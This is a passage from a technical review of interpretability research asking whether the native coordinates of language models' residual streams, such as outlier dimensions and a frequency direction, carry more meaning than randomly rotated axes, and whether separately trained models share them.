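Finding d takes one least-squares fit to the log frequencies, without running the model. Liu and colleagues found a good fit in every family they tried (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), with models from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In Pythia models, the error falls by a factor of ten within a few hundred training steps, well before the outliers appeared in Pythia-12b. The fit is good in Gemma even though the outliers in Gemma-9b barely affected its predictions. They tested a later generation of Gemma, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it is consistent with the idea that a model can represent frequency without assigning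 it to outlier dimensions.

They then split the final vector into λd and a remainder at right angles to d. λ measures how heavily the model relies on frequency. It starts high and falls as a passage provides more context, but it stays high if they shuffle the tokens and jumps back up if they splice in a different article. This variation looks different from the near-constant outliers of Macocco and colleagues, but λ depends on the whole vector, so coordinates other than the very large ones could be responsible for the changes.

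Lowering λ can improve a small Llama model's results on grade-school math problems. Raising λ makes them worse, as do changes of matched size along random directions. The random-direction comparison is a stricter control than removing random small coordinates. However, the finding is about the direction d, and how much of d lies on the outlier coordinates remains to be measured.

### Coordinate 275

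One training run of a GPT-2-scale model shows how the frequency direction might end up close to an axis. After 600 steps, a vector that was negative in coordinate 275 and zero in the other 767 produced a prediction close to the token frequencies. MLP neurons could make this coordinate more negative when the context was ambiguous and less negative when they detected a specific fact, so one can read it as a measure of uncertainty.

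In this run, the effect seems to have started with the random initial embedding of the word "the", whose most extreme entry was −3.72, at coordinate 275. Because "the" makes up about 3.4% of the training text, that entry pulled the coordinate's average below zero. The first training step gave lower unembedding weights on coordinate 275 to tokens that often follow "the", which tend to be common tokens. In the second step, the MLP neurons, which were learning to favour common tokens, pushed the coordinate further down for 98% of inputs, and the two changes reinforced each other.

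The starting value alone can't explain why the frequency information ended up along an axis. If the entries of the embedding of "the" had a standard deviation of about 1, the embedding's length was about 28, so "the" shifted the stream's average more than seven times as far along the embedding's direction as along coordinate 275. Gradient descent alone would not have favoured the coordinate. Toy models with two coordinates, trained with stochastic gradient descent, are consistent with this. From an ordinary random start, they spread the frequency information over both coordinates, and they put it on one only when that coordinate began with much larger values. Something else must have favoured the axes in the full-sized model, and the obvious candidate is Adam's separate step size for each coordinate.

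The direction that best reproduced the token frequencies put about half its weight on coordinate 275 and about a quarter each on 360 and 573. The three favoured somewhat different tokens. Compared with 275, coordinate 360 favoured tokens that can start a document, such as "The" and "A", while 573 favoured fragments from inside words, such as "gorithm". These are the most specific meanings anyone has assigned to individual large coordinates, but they come from one run, with no ablation and no comparison with rotated axes.

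The model had no output bias, which could have stored the frequencies directly. But adding one might not have removed the direction. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), the average state of a small language model also decodes to the most common tokens, and adding a learned output bias shortened that average state by only 6%.

### Labels from fine-tuning

Large coordinates can also come to encode new information during fine-tuning. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then predicted the answer using only the coordinate with the highest variance, by checking whether its value was above or below a threshold fitted on training examples.

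For GPT-2, average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7%. Pythia-410m's accuracy did not fall on a question-answering task, but on a small test of logical entailment it fell from 71.9% to 47.7%, which is worse than guessing. For BERT, the average fell from 83.6% to 69.4%. Sometimes a different coordinate predicted the label better. For example, BERT's fifth-largest outlier was almost as accurate as the full model on the question-answering task, but its largest was not.

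Rudman and colleagues tried every coordinate in turn and found that accuracy rose strongly with variance. We would expect this if fine-tuning separates the two classes along some direction that has a component on each of the large coordinates. A threshold on the direction of greatest variance might do as well or better, even if that direction doesn't line up with any coordinate. They didn't test rotated axes or remove the coordinate from the model, so their result shows that the label can be read from the coordinate, but not that the axis is special or that the model relies on it. The largest outliers in GPT-2 were also the same before and after fine-tuning, so they were already large before the model was trained on the labels.

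### A real job or bookkeeping?

One reading is that the large coordinates have interpretable jobs, so basis alignment has produced at least a few meaningful units. Another is that these jobs are bookkeeping: tracking word frequency, controlling scale and giving attention heads a default position to attend to. A model would need some direction for each of these jobs under any optimizer, and Adam only makes that direction lie close to an axis.

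Even well-controlled ablations can't decide between these interpretations, because removing coordinate 275 from a model has exactly the same effect as removing the matching direction from a rotated copy, where that direction isn't a coordinate. An ablation can show that a direction matters, but finding out whether it matters that the direction is an axis requires studying training.

To test this, one would train the same model twice, once with Adam and once with an optimizer that doesn't favour the native axes. In each model, one would fit the frequency direction with the method of Liu and colleagues, measure how much of it lies on its few largest coordinates, and then remove it. As a control, one would make an equally large change along another direction. If the model is only tracking word frequency and the axis doesn't matter, both models should have the direction, removing it should harm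 them equally, and only its concentration on the axes should differ. If the axis itself matters, the second model should lack a single frequency direction or handle common words less well.

Existing results favour the bookkeeping interpretation. The OrthoAdam model of Kaul and colleagues had no heavy tails but came close to Adam's perplexity, which it could hardly have done without representing how common words are. The case is stronger for massive activations, because their proposed functions depend on a vector's length or on a fixed direction, and models can do without these activations.

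But bookkeeping can be interpretable too. It is useful to know that a coordinate carries much of the frequency direction in a particular model, and basis alignment makes this easy to discover. Coordinates 275, 360 and 573 separate document openings from word fragments, which is the best hint that the axes might add something more. One could test this by rotating just those three axes among themselves and checking whether the new axes separate the two equally well.

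## Do coordinates carry more meaning than randomly rotated axes?

Only a handful of coordinates are very large, so even fully explaining them wouldn't show whether the hundreds or thousands of others carry meaning. One way to find out is to compare those others with randomly rotated axes. A rotation preserves every distance between activations, so the rotated axes hold the same information as the native ones and only divide it up differently. If native coordinates match something outside the model, such as grammatical number or another model's coordinates, better than rotated ones do, then the way training divided the information isn't arbitrary. Without this comparison, finding a coordinate that seems meaningful is weak evidence, because random directions often seem meaningful too.

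### Image networks

The problem first came up with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the test images that most activated each unit in a layer. These images usually shared something, such as a diagonal stroke in handwritten digits. The images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer had just as much in common. The same was true in AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, rather than in individual units.

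Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at the few that scored highest. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead counted the concepts that units detected, using images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. A unit qualified as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped sufficiently with the regions that had that label. After a random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated units were just as useful for classification, because the next layer can undo a rotation. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in a second network. These results could be consistent with Szegedy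 and colleagues' finding if random directions pick out images that look alike but don't correspond to any one labelled concept.

However, AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit, so its axes have a special role by design. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) found that separately trained image networks agree better in their native axes than in rotated ones, even when they differ in architecture or training images, and suggested ReLU as a reason. Residual coordinates have no such nonlinearity, so we can't predict from these results whether their axes are special too.

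### An automated score for the residual stream

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in the residual streams of small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 read text on which a direction was very active and describe what the direction seemed to detect. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the direction would be on other text. The direction's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

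They averaged the scores of 150 directions of each type in every layer. Besides native coordinates and random directions, they tested three types that an algorithm finds from the activations:

- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance
- independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values are as far from Gaussian as possible
- sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions

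Native coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. SAE features scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and SAE features were hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer.

In one example, Cunningham and colleagues found the coordinate that responded most strongly to an apostrophe in a test sentence. Many of its highest values were on apostrophes, but its middle and lower values were mostly on other tokens. One SAE feature, by contrast, responded almost entirely to apostrophes. The coordinate was only the tenth most important input to that feature, so much of the apostrophe signal was in other coordinates.

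Later work makes the tie in scores between coordinates and random directions less informative than it looked. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar automated scores for SAEs trained on real Pythia models and on versions with randomized weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some parts frozen at or near random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. If scores barely differ between trained and random models, they could easily fail to reflect a small difference between coordinates and random directions. Averaging over 150 coordinates would also hide a minority of informative ones.

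The benchmark *MIB* (2025) instead tests whether a set of directions encodes a quantity that the model uses. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If we copy the right part of the residual stream from the second problem into the first, the model should omit the carry and answer 32 instead of 42. When the choice of coordinates to copy was learned, native coordinates were a strong baseline. PCA and SAE features did no better, although directions trained specifically for the task did. This result is more favorable to coordinates than that of Cunningham and colleagues. But *MIB* has no randomly rotated baseline, and selecting many coordinates at once can reproduce much of any direction in any set of axes.

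### Matching axes one at a time

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on 12 language models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama 3.2, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The largest had 3 billion parameters. Mamba has a residual stream, although it isn't a transformer and has no attention layers.

Their method compares a model's axes with a set of targets and needs no written descriptions. The targets can be another model's coordinates, measurements of brain activity or linguistic properties. All of these vary from one sentence or word to the next, so one can correlate them with the values along each axis. For each target, the method finds the axis with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, on one part of the data, then measures that axis's correlation with the target on held-out data. The final score is the average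 over all targets. The held-out data matter because the best of a thousand axes will fit the first part of the data fairly well by luck.

Rotating the axes can lower this score. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and a target follows the first one exactly. The best correlation between the target and any one coordinate is 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new axis mixes the two coordinates equally, and the best correlation falls to 0.71. With 768 such coordinates and a random rotation, the best correlation would be about 0.12. Real coordinates are correlated with each other, so a random rotation usually lowers the score much less than in this example.

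de Varda and colleagues computed the score for three sets of axes: the native ones, random rotations of them, and an optimal rotation, which they found by adjusting the axes step by step to raise the score. They also rotated the native axes gradually towards each random set. If the native axes were arbitrary, the score should stay level along the way. If they were the best possible axes for the targets, they should do as well as the optimal rotation.

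### What they found

De Varda and colleagues first used 627 sentences to compare the coordinates of Pythia-160m with those of each of the other 11 models and of a second Pythia-160m trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with random ones, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Native axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models matched best overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for models from different families.

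The second set of targets came from brain scans (fMRI) of nine people reading the same sentences in two experiments. Each target was the activity of one voxel, a small block of brain tissue, in the regions that respond to language. Random rotation lowered the score by 17% in one experiment, from 0.065 to 0.054, and by 27% in the other, from 0.071 to 0.052. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. The scores are low partly because the measurements are noisy. The same voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.1 on average.

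The last targets were five kinds of linguistic feature. Three are labels that separate correct from incorrect examples, and two are average human ratings of words.

| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score with optimal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences (12 types of rule) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
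| Correct categories, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings for six senses, such as sight and smell | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings for pleasantness, arousal and control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native advantage ranged from 0.003 to 0.045 across the 12 types of grammatical rule and was statistically significant for eight of them. It tended to be larger for rules that affect the form of a word, such as agreement and irregular endings, than for purely structural ones. Native axes also had the higher average score at all four depths that de Varda and colleagues checked for each of the eight targets (other models, two brain experiments and five kinds of feature), and the difference was significant in 28 of the 32 cases.

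### "Partially canonical"

Native axes do better than random ones but much worse than the optimal rotation. de Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical". They come closest to the optimum on the brain data. With all voxels in the language regions included, the scores for random, native and optimal axes were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other, so native axes cover about a third of the distance from random to optimal. They fall further short for other models' coordinates and for linguistic features.

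For a single linguistic feature, the optimal score is the score of the direction that predicts the feature best, because a rotation can turn any direction into an axis. Linear probes look for the same kind of direction, and they have long shown that language models represent grammar and word meaning along directions. The low native scores mean that these directions mostly don't lie along single coordinates.

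A single set of axes can suit all the features. De Varda and colleagues looked for one rotation that works for all of them at once, and it scored within 0.015 of the separate rotations. That isn't very surprising, because the features add up to only 23 targets and even the smallest models have 768 coordinates. But it shows that each model had room to give every one of these properties its own coordinate, so a shortage of axes doesn't explain why training didn't do so.

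De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes of image and sound networks, and of the visual and auditory parts of the brain, are much closer to the optimum. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that these axes are consistent between people, between networks, and between brains and networks. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may be different because the same coordinates have to serve grammar, meaning and reasoning at once. The architecture might explain the difference equally well, since the image networks in such comparisons often have a nonlinearity on every unit.

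The difference between 0.27 and 0.25 is almost certainly not due to chance. When all 12 models agree, the test that de Varda and colleagues used gives p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 12 models. But agreement among models doesn't measure the size of the effect, which is small. A correlation of 0.27 means that a coordinate accounts for about 7% of the variance in its match, compared with about 6% for 0.25. A coarser measure could easily miss an effect this small. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* describes the axes of separately trained Pythia-70m models as random rotations of each other "to first approximation", which doesn't rule out a slight preference for the original axes.

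The small effect also helps reconcile this study with the earlier finding that coordinates were about as interpretable as random directions. Cunningham and colleagues measured how interpretable an average coordinate is, while de Varda and colleagues measured how well the best coordinate matches a given feature. If only 20 of a model's 768 coordinates were informative and the rest were arbitrary, the average would hardly change, but the best match could improve for many features. The advantage therefore doesn't imply that a randomly chosen coordinate is likely to mean anything.

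### Sparser readouts

de Varda and colleagues also tested how many coordinates one needs to read off a feature. They trained a linear model to predict each feature from all the coordinates together and measured the kurtosis of its weights. A high value means that a few coordinates do most of the work. After rescaling the coordinates so that they all varied equally, they found that the weights were more concentrated in the native axes than in random rotations for every model, and for labels and ratings alike.

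Unlike the matching scores, this finding isn't limited to one coordinate per feature. A feature might correlate only weakly with each individual coordinate and still be easy to read from ten of them together. If so, small groups of coordinates may be a more useful unit of analysis than individual ones.

de Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrated features interfere less with each other, both when the model processes text and when it learns. They acknowledge that they didn't test this. The linear models were also their own, trained on the activations from outside, so it is still unclear whether the language model's later layers read the features from the same few coordinates. To find out, one would have to change those coordinates and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

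### Could a few large coordinates explain the result?

The native axes could have an advantage merely because they keep very large coordinates separate from the rest. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has 20 times the standard deviation of each of the others, and all are uncorrelated. A random rotation mixes this coordinate into every new axis with a weight of about 1/√768. If the others each have a variance of 1, it contributes 400/768, or about 0.52, to the variance of a typical new axis, while the other 767 together contribute about 1. The large coordinate then accounts for about a third of the axis's variance, which lowers the axis's correlation with anything the others carry by about 19%. Choosing the best axis for each target would avoid part of this loss, but the native axes would still do better, even if the 767 ordinary coordinates were arbitrary.

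de Varda and colleagues took two precautions that bear on this. They left out the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because the activations there were often orders of magnitude larger and inflated their results. They also rescaled all coordinates to vary equally. Correlations ignore scale anyway, so the rescaling can affect the comparison only if it came before the rotation. Their description suggests that it did, though it isn't explicit. In that case, the large coordinate in the example would count no more than any other, and the 19% loss would disappear.

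Even after rescaling, a few coordinates could still produce the native advantage, because several targets can share the same best-matching coordinate. A coordinate that tracks something general, such as how common the words in a sentence are, might be the best match for dozens of targets. Khosla and Williams criticize this kind of matching because two unrelated networks can both appear identical to a third, wider one. Rotation doesn't change the width, so width can't explain the native advantage, but heavily shared coordinates could. De Varda and colleagues don't report repeating the analysis without the outlier dimensions or counting how many different coordinates the matches use, either of which could test this.

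The timing is some evidence against this explanation, because the outliers in Pythia-410m were present long before most of the native advantage appeared. Outlier dimensions may well contribute to the advantage, but they probably don't explain all of it.

The results also depend slightly on how the matching treats negative correlations. If only positive correlations count, as in earlier work by Khosla and colleagues, the advantage in the second brain experiment becomes marginal, but the other conclusions hold. De Varda and colleagues trace this difference to the late layers of the largest GPT-2, where all coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The native axes therefore can't match voxels that do the opposite. A random rotation flips some of the axes, so it can match both kinds of voxel.

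### How much of this is due to Adam?

Across five sizes of Pythia, the native advantage averaged 0.003 at initialization, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end of training. In the four larger sizes, the scores for native and random axes both peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then dropped and only partly recovered, while the gap between them slowly widened. The growth in the native advantage therefore doesn't simply reflect the models becoming more alike.

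So the cause is probably something about training, but this doesn't show that it's Adam, because de Varda and colleagues didn't compare optimizers and none of their models was trained with a rotation-equivariant one.

The earlier symmetry argument implies that with a rotation-equivariant optimizer and a single normalization gain, native axes would have no advantage over random ones, on average, for any target. This holds even though MLP neurons have a nonlinearity, because the directions in which they write to the stream would be no more likely to align with its axes than with any others. The untested idea that coordinates inherit their responses from MLP neurons is therefore not a full alternative to Adam as an explanation, because something must still favour the residual axes before the neurons could pass their meaning on to the coordinates. Adam's separate step sizes could favour those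 axes, but so could separate normalization gains, which most current language models have.

Image transformers provide some indirect evidence, because native coordinates stand out in some of them even though their layer outputs have no nonlinearity either. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used each model's coordinates to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, kept only the coordinates with the largest weights, and fitted the prediction again. In several models, a small set of native coordinates predicted the responses better than an equally small set of random axes, and sometimes as well as principal components.

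Among models with the same architecture, this effect was larger in those trained to match images with captions, or trained on unlabelled images, than in those trained to classify labelled images. Robinson and Bonner mention the optimizer as a leading explanation but didn't test it. Researchers usually train all of these models with Adam or a close variant, so the optimizer is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Adam might be necessary for the effect, and the data and training objective might determine its strength.

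A competing view is that networks settle on certain axes because those axes help them perform the task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers and rewarded each one for either matching or not matching the axes of a reference network. Those rewarded for matching became more accurate, which the researchers see as evidence that the axes are useful when units have a nonlinearity. But their measure of matching also depends on the overall arrangement of the activations, so the other networks may have become less accurate because they had to avoid a good arrangement. A network that differed from the reference only by a rotation would have been a better control. In the residual stream, at least, shared axes don't seem to be necessary, since the "independent rotations" model of Elhage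 and colleagues lacked them and did as well as the baseline.

A fairly simple experiment would settle Adam's role. Researchers would train several copies of a small language model with Adam and several with an optimizer that does not depend on the native axes, such as OrthoAdam, all with a single normalization gain, and then run the matching test on both groups. Each group needs several seeds because the effect is only about 0.02. If Adam is responsible, the native advantage should appear in the Adam group and vanish in the other. If it vanishes in both, the separate per-coordinate gains were probably the cause. If it remains in both, some other part of training must favour the axes.

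## Do separately trained models use the same coordinates?

In the matching test, which paired coordinates one at a time, separately trained models agreed slightly better in their native axes than in rotated ones. Another approach is to fit a single rotation that maps one model's whole residual stream onto another's, then examine that rotation. If training put the same features on the axes in every run, the rotation should do little more than reorder the axes. Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, fitted such rotations in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* and concluded that they are random.

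McCann studied nine Pythia-70m models (d = 512) trained from different random seeds, and two-layer transformers (d = 64) trained to check nested brackets.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder between runs

McCann trained an SAE on one seed's activations, applied it to another seed's activations on the same text, and measured how well it rebuilt them:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

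A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The score can also be negative. For example, if the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the SAE outputs 3, 2 and 1, the squared errors add up to 8 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 2, so the score is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

In Pythia-70m, the average score on other seeds ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and it was negative in all the deeper layers. McCann then rotated the second seed's activations to match the first seed's as closely as possible. Let A and B hold the two models' activations, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix R that makes the squared differences between A R and B as small as possible. It has an exact solution:

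AᵀB = U Σ Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ

AᵀB measures how each coordinate of one model varies with each coordinate of the other. Its singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is a stretch. Procrustes fitting drops Σ and keeps UVᵀ.

After this rotation, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on the other Pythia seeds. In the bracket models with no shared weights, scores ranged from −1.53 to −0.58 before the rotation and from 0.965 to 0.987 after it.

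This recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because the score only compares the SAE's output with its own input. In another group of bracket models, McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the SAE still scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A rotation that only aligned the directions of greatest variance could therefore restore most of the score, even if the models' features differed.

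A better test is whether an SAE feature fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation matches some real content, but the two streams aren't exact rotated copies of each other.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found a similar approximate match between models from different families. For each word, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction in the residual stream that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words into the second model. Pushing the second model along a mapped direction changed the scores of other words in much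 the same pattern as pushing it along its own direction for that word. The rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 in late layers. A linear map that could also stretch the space reached 0.85 and 0.78.

### What shared axes would look like

Even if Adam put the same features on the axes in every run, we shouldn't expect coordinate 214 in one model to match coordinate 214 in another, because Adam works the same way whatever the order and signs of the coordinates. In that case, R should be close to a signed permutation matrix, which has a single 1 or −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

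McCann first measured how far R is from the identity matrix I, using the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. For an orthogonal matrix, this is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R),

where tr R is the sum of the diagonal entries. In a random rotation, these entries are small and mostly cancel, so the distance is about √1024 = 32.0. In a random signed permutation, one coordinate stays in its place on average, with a random sign, so the trace is again near zero and the distance is again about 32.0. The observed average of 31.99 therefore rules out axes with the same order and signs, but it can't separate a random rotation from shared axes in a different order.

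The distance from R to the nearest permutation can show whether the two models use the same coordinates in a different order. The same formula applies, with the trace replaced by S, the sum of the 512 entries that the permutation selects, one from each row and column. If R were a signed permutation with random signs, an ordinary permutation could select the roughly 256 entries equal to 1 and zeros for the rest. The distance would then be about √(1024 − 2 × 256) = 22.6, or 0 if the search also allowed sign flips.

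A random rotation has no large entries. A typical entry has size 1/√512, or 0.044, and the largest of the 512 in a row is about 0.134. Even if the search could select the largest entry in every row, S would be only about 69 and the distance 29.8. With sign flips, the search could also select large negative entries, which raises the typical maximum to 0.143 and lowers the distance to about 29.6. The true distances should be slightly higher, because the search can't select the same column for two rows.

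| Relationship between the runs | Distance to identity | Distance to nearest permutation | Same, with sign flips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same axes, same order and signs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same axes, random order and signs | 32.0 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Random rotation | 32.0 | 29.8 or slightly more | 29.6 or slightly more |

McCann observed 29.6, which is far from what shared axes would give. The paper mentions only permutations, not sign flips. It attributes the gap between 29.6 and 32.0 to the search, which will find somewhat large entries in any random matrix, but gives no simulated value for comparison. If the search didn't allow sign flips, the fitted rotations are slightly closer to a permutation than random ones should be.

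### The eigenvalue test

In a blog post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to look especially closely at the claim that R is a uniform random draw from all rotations. The main evidence is a test of R's eigenvalues, which lie on a circle in the complex plane if R is orthogonal. McCann compared their angles with those of simulated random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For individual pairs of models, the gap was between 0.007 and 0.010, with p ≈ 1.000.

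A random signed permutation would pass this test too. A permutation moves coordinates in cycles, and a cycle of k coordinates has k eigenvalues evenly spaced around the unit circle, with or without sign flips. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles, so its eigenvalues cover the circle almost evenly. Their gap from a uniform distribution would be less than 0.02, and the test can only detect a gap of about 0.06 or more at the 5% level.

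A matrix's eigenvalues and its distance to the identity stay the same when we describe the matrix in different axes, so neither can show whether R lines up with the native axes. Of the three measures, only the distance to the nearest permutation is relevant evidence.

In the independent bracket models, even the distance to the identity differs from the random value. It ranged from 10.80 to 11.25, while random rotations of 64 dimensions almost always fall within about 0.2 of 11.31. One likely reason is that every bracket model receives token position information through the same six fixed dimensions. If R left six directions unchanged and rotated the rest randomly, the distance would be √(128 − 12), or about 10.8.

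### A slight preference inside a nearly random rotation

These results don't contradict the native-axis advantage that de Varda and colleagues found. Between fully trained Pythia seeds, the advantage was only 0.009 to 0.017, depending on model size, and they tested sizes including 70m.

A preference that small would hardly change the fitted rotation. Suppose it raised each selected entry of R by 0.01, from 0.134 to 0.144. S would rise by about 5, and the distance to the nearest permutation would fall from 29.8 to 29.6. The observed distance is also 29.6, so if McCann's search excluded sign flips, the result could reflect the same preference. A handful of almost perfectly matched coordinates, perhaps outlier dimensions, would have a similar effect. Twenty perfect matches would lower the distance to about 29.2, so a larger group of shared axes seems unlikely.

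But the fit might miss shared axes with low variance. McCann centred the activations without rescaling them, so a coordinate with 20 times the standard deviation of another counts 400 times as much in the squared error. When two streams don't match exactly, the fit can reduce the total error by rotating a low-variance coordinate to account for some of the error left in a high-variance one. R could then mix many low-variance coordinates even if the two runs share them.

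This could make a partial match harder to detect, but Procrustes fitting would still find an exact one. If one run's coordinates were copies of the other's, reordered and with some signs flipped, the fit would recover that signed permutation even if some coordinates varied very little.

McCann's comparison of two checkpoints from a single Pythia-70m run also suggests that the fit can detect strong alignment. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the rotation at one layer had a distance of 16.81 from the identity. By the formula above, its diagonal entries averaged 0.72, compared with nearly zero between seeds. A few high-variance coordinates can't produce an average that high over all 512. If two seeds had shared their axes this closely but in a different order, the distance to the nearest signed permutation would also have been about 17 or less.

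The matching test is further evidence against a large hidden group of shared low-variance axes. It gives every coordinate equal weight, so many strongly shared axes of this kind would have produced a native advantage much larger than 0.017. A direct check would be to rescale every coordinate to equal variance, repeat the Procrustes fit, and compare the best signed permutation with the best ones for simulated random rotations.

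Adam's basis alignment therefore gives separately trained models only a slight tendency to use the same axes. Each run can have its own outliers and heavy tails while the directions of its features, relative to the axes, are nearly unrelated to those in other runs. This is consistent with the symmetry argument, and *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the same point about idealized networks for any invertible change of axes.

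### Does a directly matching dictionary contradict this?

One of McCann's measurements suggests that the seeds share axes, in the same order. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared, without any rotation, the directions the SAEs use to rebuild activations. In the middle layers of Pythia-70m, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in the other seed's SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches had an average similarity between 0.91 and 0.93. If the streams were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best match among 4,096 directions should have a similarity of only about 0.16.

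McCann's explanation is that the directions the SAE writes with agree across seeds, while those it reads with are rotated. This is hard to accept because an SAE has to rebuild activations in its own model's coordinates, so if the stream is rotated, both sets of directions should be too. The SAEs may instead have started from the same random weights and moved little during training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs can score well with parts frozen near random values. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would show whether the similarity comes from the models.

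### Labels belong to one run

If a researcher finds that coordinate 214 tracks grammatical number in one Pythia model, they still know almost nothing about what coordinate 214 does in a model trained from another seed. Searching the second model for the best-matching coordinate helps a little, but even between the two Pythia-160m seeds, best-matching coordinates shared only about 9% of their variance.

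Directions have the same problem until one corrects for the rotation. McCann took three directions from one Pythia-70m seed, including one that separates positive from negative sentences, and added them unchanged to the streams of other seeds. The other models' predictions changed between 1.8 and 10 times as much as the original model's, which suggests that the additions disrupted them rather than steering them. Murphy and Brostow found that rotated directions can keep much of their effect, even in another model family. A coordinate's label can transfer in the same way, but in the second model it then describes a direction that usually mixes many coordinates.

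Coordinates stay much more consistent within a single run, but labels from an earlier checkpoint still need checking. The SAE transfer between the two Pythia-70m checkpoints scored −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, even though the average diagonal entry was 0.72. That comparison covers only one layer of one model. Fine-tuning seems to disturb the stream less. McCann cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on a base model usually still work on its chat version after light fine-tuning.

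## Can features be read from the signs of the coordinates?

The matching tests gave native coordinates only a slight advantage over rotated ones. In *Bag of Dims* (June 2026), Nalagatla, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, makes the much stronger claim that one can read features directly from the native coordinates without training a probe or an SAE. In this view, a coordinate's sign carries content, its magnitude reflects confidence, and a feature is a pattern of signs over many coordinates. For example, tokens for animals might usually be positive on coordinates 47, 512 and 1893 and negative on 203 and 678.

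The October version of *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) revises and extends the earlier experiments. Neither version tests whether randomly rotated axes would work as well, and there is a mathematical reason to expect they often would.

### From 50 tokens to a sign pattern

The method starts by running every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and recording the signs of its residual stream at one layer. To find the pattern for animals, one chooses 50 animal tokens, called anchors. For each coordinate, let p be the share of anchors with a positive value and q the share of all other tokens with a positive value. The coordinate's score is

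(1 + |p − q|) / 2.

A coordinate that is positive for 80% of the animals and 20% of other tokens scores 0.8, and one whose sign is unrelated to the category scores 0.5. The method keeps the coordinates that score at least 0.75 and records the sign that animals usually have on each. It then rates any token by the share of these coordinates on which the token's sign matches the usual animal sign.

Nalagatla tried this on 175 categories, including emotions, numbers, professions and programming terms. The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that a random token in the category gets a higher rating than a random token outside it. The last column comes from a separate test on 200 prompts, in which Nalagatla set every magnitude in the final vector to 1. It shows how often the model's original top prediction for the next token stayed in the top five.

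| Model | Coordinates | Best single coordinate (mean score) | Sign pattern (mean AUC) | First choice still in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.801 | 0.980 | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.772 | 0.975 | 72.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.844 | 0.993 | 93.0% |
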